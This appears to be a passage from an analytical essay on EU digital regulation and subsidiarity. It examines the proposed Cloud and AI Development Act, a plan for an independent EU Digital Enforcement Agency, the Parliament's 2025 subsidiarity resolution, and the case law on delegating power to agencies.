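The EU would gain some independence, because the US government could no longer get Lithuanian court files by ordering an American company to produce them. But Lithuania would lose the power to decide which of two dangers worries it more, and it might get worse service, at least until European providers catch up.

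Supporters can reply that Lithuania's freedom was already limited. A ministry that depends on one of three foreign companies can lose its service through a decision that Lithuanian voters have no say in, whereas Lithuania has a say in EU rules through its ministers in the Council and its members of the European Parliament. If EU demand helps more European providers grow, the ministry may eventually have a wider choice. This is the best argument for the proposal, but it depends on those providers growing.

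The rules could also restrict a government that wants more independence. A French city might want level 3 for its school records even if the risk assessment assigns them level 1. The explanatory memorandum describes level 1 as a minimum, but Article 30 does not expressly allow the city to demand more. Irion and Warso warn that the framework could become a ceiling on sovereignty requirements. The Commission could presumably also use its power to correct an "inappropriate" level to lower one, which would override the city's choice without making the EU more independent.

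### Uncertain rules for providers and buyers

The Commission chose a regulation to provide legal certainty. Common criteria would help, but Inside Global Tech expects significant uncertainty for cloud providers until the member states finish their risk assessments. An American company must decide whether to pay for separate European operations before it knows how many contracts will require level 2. The Commission could also change the criteria by delegated act, and would have to review them at least every 18 months.

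The timetable also has gaps. States would have to designate their acceleration zones six months after the regulation enters into force, but the regulation would apply only after a year. Public bodies would need recognised services from that day, which is also the states' deadline for naming the authorities that recognise them. Other states would then have 60 days to review each decision. Small providers could declare their own compliance with level 1, but hardly any large provider could be recognised in time. Parliament and the Council can easily correct such dates, as they did with those in the AI Act.

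A more serious problem is the Commission's power over private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and banking. Assessments of their cloud use would be voluntary, but the Commission could make them compulsory by delegated act and prescribe measures to reduce the risks. The treaties allow delegated acts only on non-essential matters, and whether a private bank may keep its cloud provider seems to be an essential one.

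### Positions and negotiations

The member states asked for part of this law in December 2025, when the Council called for common criteria for sovereign cloud services to deal with dependence and the reach of foreign laws. That call does not amount to consent to Article 29(5), and it is not yet clear how individual governments view that power or whether any national parliament has sent a reasoned opinion. A parliament would do best to ask why a state cannot assess the risks to its own ministries, since an objection based on national security is about conferral rather than subsidiarity.

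The European Committee of the Regions is preparing an opinion on the Act, led by René Jansen, according to its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*. Towns and regions would have to apply many of the Act's rules, but the Committee could not challenge the rules in court for breach of subsidiarity, because neither Article 114 nor Article 173 requires the EU to consult it.

Companies' positions mostly depend on whether they would gain or lose business. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators that sell or hope to sell cloud services, welcomes the proposal and wants "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements. It also wants faster permits outside the acceleration zones, because it fears that a few large companies could crowd smaller companies out of the zones.

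The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large American technology companies, opposes the proposal in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Its charge of discrimination has some basis, because levels 3 and 4 exclude providers based on who controls them, though trade law may permit that. Its charge of fragmentation is weaker, because the proposal would replace differing national criteria with common ones. The 27 national risk assessments could still put the same activity at different levels, which Article 29(5) is partly meant to prevent. Reducing fragmentation further would mean taking more power away from the member states.

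Members of the European Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). On 18 November 2026, the Parliament's research service still listed the proposal as legislation in progress.

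## The proposal for a European digital agency and the call for fewer EU laws

The cloud proposal would add to the Commission's long list of digital powers. The European Parliament and two experts have objected to how those powers have grown, but they propose nearly opposite remedies. In November 2025 Parliament called on the EU to legislate less, repeal some laws, and consider cooperation between national authorities before creating new agencies. In September 2026 the two experts proposed an independent EU agency to enforce digital law, because they consider the Commission too political for the job.

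The Commission is simplifying EU rules while also planning new ones. *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) describes a speech in which von der Leyen claimed that 12 simplification packages were saving about €17 billion a year, and minutes later announced the KIDS Act.

### How the agency would work

Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen is an analyst of technology and democracy. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, propose three steps:

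1. From 2027, EU-level bodies for data, platforms, AI, cybersecurity, telecoms and competition would meet in a forum to share information and write joint guidance. The Commission would chair it without a vote, and the forum could not bind anyone.
2. During the EU's 2028–2034 budget, a Digital Enforcement Agency would start to investigate and fine companies.
3. Later, treaty changes would give such agencies a firmer legal footing and extend the model to cybersecurity, telecoms and competition.

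The agency would take over enforcement of the DSA's rules for very large platforms, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on "gatekeepers" such as Apple and Google. It would supervise 20 to 24 companies. The Commission would still decide which companies have the strictest duties.

An executive board would make the final decisions on breaches and fines. The Council would appoint the board's chair and five other full-time members from a Commission shortlist, after the Parliament's approval. The Commission's representative would have no vote. Companies could appeal to an internal board and then to the EU courts.

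Zenner and Koomen would create the digital agency by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes. Nobody has much interest in defending that body as it is, and converting it attracts less opposition than creating a new institution. According to the paper's summary, the plan needs "no standalone legislative proposal", but the detailed version requires a founding act and amendments to several digital laws, because the existing agency cannot impose fines.

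The staffing plan is also optimistic. About 350 of the 450 to 500 employees would come from the Commission's enforcement units, but that number counts planned posts. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July. Fees from the supervised companies could pay for more people, but the EU could charge them without an agency.

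### 171 laws, 315 bodies and 597 mandates

The proposal's most quoted evidence is Zenner and Koomen's count of 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies, with the bodies together holding 597 mandates to govern, implement or enforce those laws. A mandate here is a task that one law gives to one body, so a single body can hold dozens.

For the count of laws, they cite *A Dataset of EU Legal and Policy Instruments for the Digital World* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025). The dataset sorts laws into 12 subjects and lists the EU-level bodies that help carry them out, but leaves out national authorities and purely advisory expert groups. Its definition of "digital" is wide enough to include research funding programmes, the common VAT system and rules on toys among the laws, and the border agency Frontex and the European Space Agency among the bodies.

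The published tables also list fewer items than the totals, with roughly 120 laws, proposals and plans, and about 90 bodies. Zenner and Koomen credit their governance figures to a forthcoming study by Zenner and J. Scott Marcus, so outsiders cannot yet check how the number of bodies grew to 315.

Some accounts already misdescribe the count. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Koomen told Euronews that enforcement of three flagship laws is split across more than 300 "EU and national bodies", but in the paper all 315 are at EU level. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) presents all 315 bodies as enforcers of the 171 laws, although many of their mandates are for other tasks. The Commission holds about a third of all the mandates, and only 18 of its own, covering 12 laws, are for enforcement.

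The count shows that the system is hard to survey. It does not show how many regulators a typical company faces, how often they contradict each other, or whether a law with five bodies works worse than a law with one. Other counts make the system look more manageable. Zenner and Marcus (2025) list 20 essential laws in *The top 20 digital laws that all digital policy experts should know*, and cep's *EU Digital Fitness Check* counts "more than a dozen major legislative instruments" since 2020.

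The paper makes a better argument with the example of TikTok, whose recommendation system has to comply with the DSA, the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's audiovisual rules, each with its own supervisors. But the proposed agency would only partly solve this, because national authorities would still enforce the audiovisual rules and, in most cases, the GDPR.

### What the Parliament's resolution demands

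The Parliament adopted its resolution on subsidiarity on 27 November 2025, by 337 votes to 245 with 12 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved* attributes the majority to the Christian Democrat, Conservative and far-right groups. The rapporteur, Marieke Ehlers, is a Dutch member of Patriots for Europe, a group that also includes the parties of Marine Le Pen and Viktor Orbán.

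The resolution is not binding. In it, the European Parliament asks the EU institutions to show "self-restraint" and to do more to apply existing laws before writing new ones. When it is unclear which level of government should act, the Parliament wants the Commission to presume the lower one unless there is evidence to the contrary. It also wants the Commission to compare the member states and show that harmonisation is not a "disguised extension of competence". The Parliament promises to propose repeals through its right to request legislation.

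For national parliaments, the resolution supports several changes:

- They would have 12 weeks for a reasoned opinion instead of eight, once the treaties are next revised. The resolution also welcomes a recommendation by the parliaments' own EU committees for 10 weeks.
- The same committees suggested lowering the threshold for a yellow card from a third of the votes to a quarter.
- A "green card" would give parliaments a more active role. The term usually means a right to ask the Commission for a proposal.
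- A single website would collect all reasoned opinions and the Commission's replies.

A lower threshold would have made no difference in the cases described here. A threshold of one quarter would require 14 of the 54 votes, and the GDPR proposal drew six. The green card could lead to more EU laws, since parliaments could use it to request them.

The resolution criticises the Court of Justice more sharply, for its reluctance to enforce subsidiarity. It insists, contrary to the ruling against Estonia, that the situation of individual states matters, and proposes discussing a separate "subsidiarity court". It also complains that Advocates General hardly engage with subsidiarity. Advocate General Ćapeta answered this complaint six months later in her opinion on the French National Assembly's case.

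Most of the 245 votes against presumably came from the Socialists, the liberals, the Greens and the Left, the main groups outside the majority. There are good objections to the text. A special court could disagree with the existing judges about the limits of EU power, which would harm legal certainty. A presumption in favour of lower levels of government would also help whoever benefits from inaction. If Ireland supervised a platform badly, for example, users in Portugal would have to prove that the EU should step in, even though they cannot vote in Ireland.

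The Parliament has not followed its own advice closely either. It asked for impact assessments "without exception", but in June 2026 it approved the AI Act amendment, for which the Commission had not carried one out. The vote suggests that majorities care less about subsidiarity when they want a particular law, though it does not show that the demand was wrong.

Both documents rely on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, and both want the EU to concentrate on making existing law work. They disagree about who should do this. The resolution asks the Commission "to always carefully consider" better coordination between national authorities before creating agencies, which fits Zenner and Koomen's first step but not their second.

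### The Meroni rule and the court cases on agencies

The treaties contain few rules on independent agencies with power over companies, so the limits come mostly from the Court. The oldest ruling, *Meroni* of 1958, concerned a scrap metal subsidy scheme that the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, had let two private bodies run. An Italian steel company contested its bill under the scheme. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, but not wide discretion, because the delegate would then make policy that is someone else's responsibility under the treaty.

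In 2006 the Court ruled on whether Article 114 allows the EU to create an agency (C-217/04). The United Kingdom had challenged the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, arguing that an agency that gives advice does not harmonise laws. The Court upheld the agency because its tasks were closely linked to existing harmonising laws and helped member states apply them in the same way. But ENISA's advice was not binding, so the ruling does little to settle whether Article 114 also allows an agency that can fine companies.

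The 2014 ruling on short selling (C-270/12) is much more useful to supporters of a digital agency. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. After the financial crisis, the EU let its securities regulator, ESMA, restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion and that Article 114 was not a valid legal basis for the power.

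The Court disagreed, against its Advocate General's advice. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board and review any ban at least every three months. The Court considered these powers precise enough for judges to review. It also accepted that, under Article 114, an agency can take decisions that bind individual companies.

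Zenner and Koomen conclude that *Meroni* "does not block this path". They also point to the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU created in 2024 to supervise and fine large financial groups. They are probably right that *Meroni* does not rule out an agency as such, but they give little attention to a Court ruling of June 2024 on the collapse of a Spanish bank. An EU agency had drawn up the plan to wind up the bank, and the Court, citing *Meroni*, held that the plan took legal effect only through the Commission's endorsement. A commentary cited in the paper's footnotes calls this a "revival" of the doctrine.

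### Could the agency fine a company or withdraw a model?

Some fines would raise few problems, such as a fine on a company that refuses to hand over documents. The agency needs to establish only what it asked for and what it received, and the law can fix the range of the fine in advance, as it does for ESMA's fines on credit rating agencies.

A fine for failing to reduce "systemic risks" is harder, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much. On a social network, that can mean weighing the harm from false claims about an election against free speech. In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Mario Mariniello says he thinks the Court would accept decisions within clear criteria, but not decisions that set precedents in a way that resembles rulemaking. The Commission could keep the most political choices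 for itself by first adopting detailed guidance that narrows the agency's discretion.

Withdrawing an AI model from the market would be the hardest case. Thousands of companies may have built products on it, so the agency would have to weigh safety against large economic losses. A temporary suspension could follow the short-selling ruling fairly closely. The law would define the danger, require the agency to consult national authorities, and make the order lapse after three months unless the agency renewed it.

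A permanent withdrawal would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the Commission had to endorse it, as with the Spanish bank. But then a foreign government could press the Commission to refuse. The decisions that most need independence are therefore likely to be the hardest to delegate.

Basing the agency on Article 114 creates a further problem that the paper does not address. That article suits the DSA and the DMA, which also rest on it, but the GDPR rests on Article 16, which requires independent authorities to supervise data protection. Under the plan, the agency could take over a cross-border GDPR case once the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had failed. The Commission, which the plan treats as too political to enforce digital law, would therefore decide when the agency could take a case from an independent national authority.

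### Political pressure and the case for independence

Supporters of the agency criticise both national regulators and the Commission. Against the regulators, they cite uneven GDPR fines and a 2021 figure from noyb that the Irish authority handled 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. Like the fine totals, that figure is better evidence about procedure than about leniency.

The complaint about the Commission is stronger. The Commission enforces digital law against American companies while it negotiates trade and security with their government. According to Zenner and Koomen, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and in early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine on Google that officials had already prepared. Bertuzzi also cites media reports that the trade commissioner had lobbied to delay a Google penalty.

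Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an agency might help. Suppose the EU gains B from enforcing a law against an American company but would lose a larger amount, D, in a trade war. If the United States is certain to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with a net loss of D − B, so the Commission does better by dropping the case. If an agency decides instead and the Commission cannot stop it, the United States gains nothing by threatening a trade war, because the threat cannot prevent enforcement, and starting one would only add to its own losses.

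The reasoning works for individual cases but less well for the law itself. Washington could still demand that the EU repeal or weaken the DSA, which the Commission, Parliament and Council have the power to do. Washington could also retaliate for domestic political reasons. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom over Ofcom's investigation of X, although the British government does not control the regulator.

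The evidence that the Commission gives in to pressure is also incomplete. Mariniello concedes that by March 2026 there was no evidence that the Commission had enforced the digital laws wrongly, though inaction is hard to prove. The Commission fined X in December 2025, and a headline beside Bertuzzi's report mentions an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs". The evidence that pressure caused delay seems clearer than the evidence that it made the Commission give in.

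Independence can also protect companies, because the Commission might otherwise enforce the law too harshly in order to favour European competitors. Research gives this argument some support. Mariniello cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries, which found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for quality. Other studies found that the benefit disappears if the government keeps control in practice.

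He nevertheless recommends an agency only for the DSA, where disputes about free speech create the most political pressure. The DMA is too closely tied to the Commission's competition work, and the rules on AI still change too often to separate the people who enforce them from those who draft them. This narrower plan seems sounder. It would need 200 to 250 staff, and the first test of the agency's powers would not involve withdrawing AI models.

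### Voters, local knowledge and networks of regulators

The main argument against an agency is that its independence also protects it from voters. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but it could only question the agency's chair. It could not remove a chair for being too strict or too lenient, because the plan allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the post. This limit is tolerable when the agency checks documents but harder to defend when it makes decisions about political speech. In January 2026 the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed Poland's law implementing the DSA, warning of "administrative censorship", and an agency that voters cannot influence would be unlikely to reassure him.

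Critics can also argue that officials in Brussels do not know local languages, laws and politics. Whether a post is illegal depends largely on national law, and a Romanian election campaign is difficult to follow from Belgium. But officials in Brussels already make the decisions about very large platforms, and the agency might add local knowledge because its supervisory teams would include officials from national authorities. The loss of local knowledge would be serious only if the agency took over cases that national authorities now handle.

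A network of national regulators is the obvious middle option. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes reforms ranging from centralisation to better coordination within the existing treaties. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) notes that the Commission's current review of digital law, the Digital Fitness Check, will examine how authorities and EU-level boards cooperate.

Networks of regulators differ greatly in their powers. Zenner and Koomen's forum could prevent two regulators from giving a company contradictory advice, but it could not make a reluctant regulator act. The European Data Protection Board can force a reluctant regulator to act, as Facebook's case showed, although that took more than four years. Such a board fits subsidiarity better than an agency does, because it keeps the work with national authorities and lets them correct each other.

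However, it would not reduce political pressure on the Commission, because no national authority can overrule the Commission under the DSA or the AI Act. The EU could address this by letting the DSA's board of national regulators require the Commission to open a case or publicly explain why not. This would be a much smaller reform than creating an agency, and it would give the states some influence over the Commission's cases. If the Commission kept the final decision, the Court would not have to accept another delegation of discretion.

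### Whose power the agency would take

For most of its work, the agency would take power from the Commission:

| Subject | Main enforcer now | Enforcer under the plan | Who would lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers under the DMA | Commission | Agency | Commission |
| Very large platforms under the DSA | Commission, mostly | Agency | Commission |
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office | Agency | Commission |
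| Smaller platforms, and AI used within one country | National authorities | National authorities | Nobody |
| Cross-border GDPR and Data Act cases | National authorities | Agency, if the Commission finds that national enforcement has failed | Member states, above all Ireland |

National governments would still lose something in the first three rows. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission has an incentive to spare a country's leading companies when it needs that government's vote. A government with such influence over the Commission would lose it, though nobody can defend that loss on subsidiarity grounds. In return, governments would appoint the agency's board through the Council.

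The plan is less clear about the limits of the agency's power over the states. The agency would act in cases with a "cross-border dimension" or a risk to the whole EU, and almost every online service crosses a border. Unless the founding act named the companies covered or set a high threshold, the agency could gradually take over AI cases from national authorities. The third step would go much further, because it would give the EU's cybersecurity and telecoms bodies enforcement powers that mostly belong to the states today. That step would need a treaty change, which any government could veto.

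Bruegel reports that ministers from 13 member states discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether enforcement needs an EU agency. If a proposal follows, national parliaments will have little reason to object on subsidiarity grounds to transferring the Commission's own powers, since no state would lose them. They could fairly object to the clause on GDPR cases and ask why a faster procedure among national authorities, which applies from April 2027, should not be tried for a few years first.
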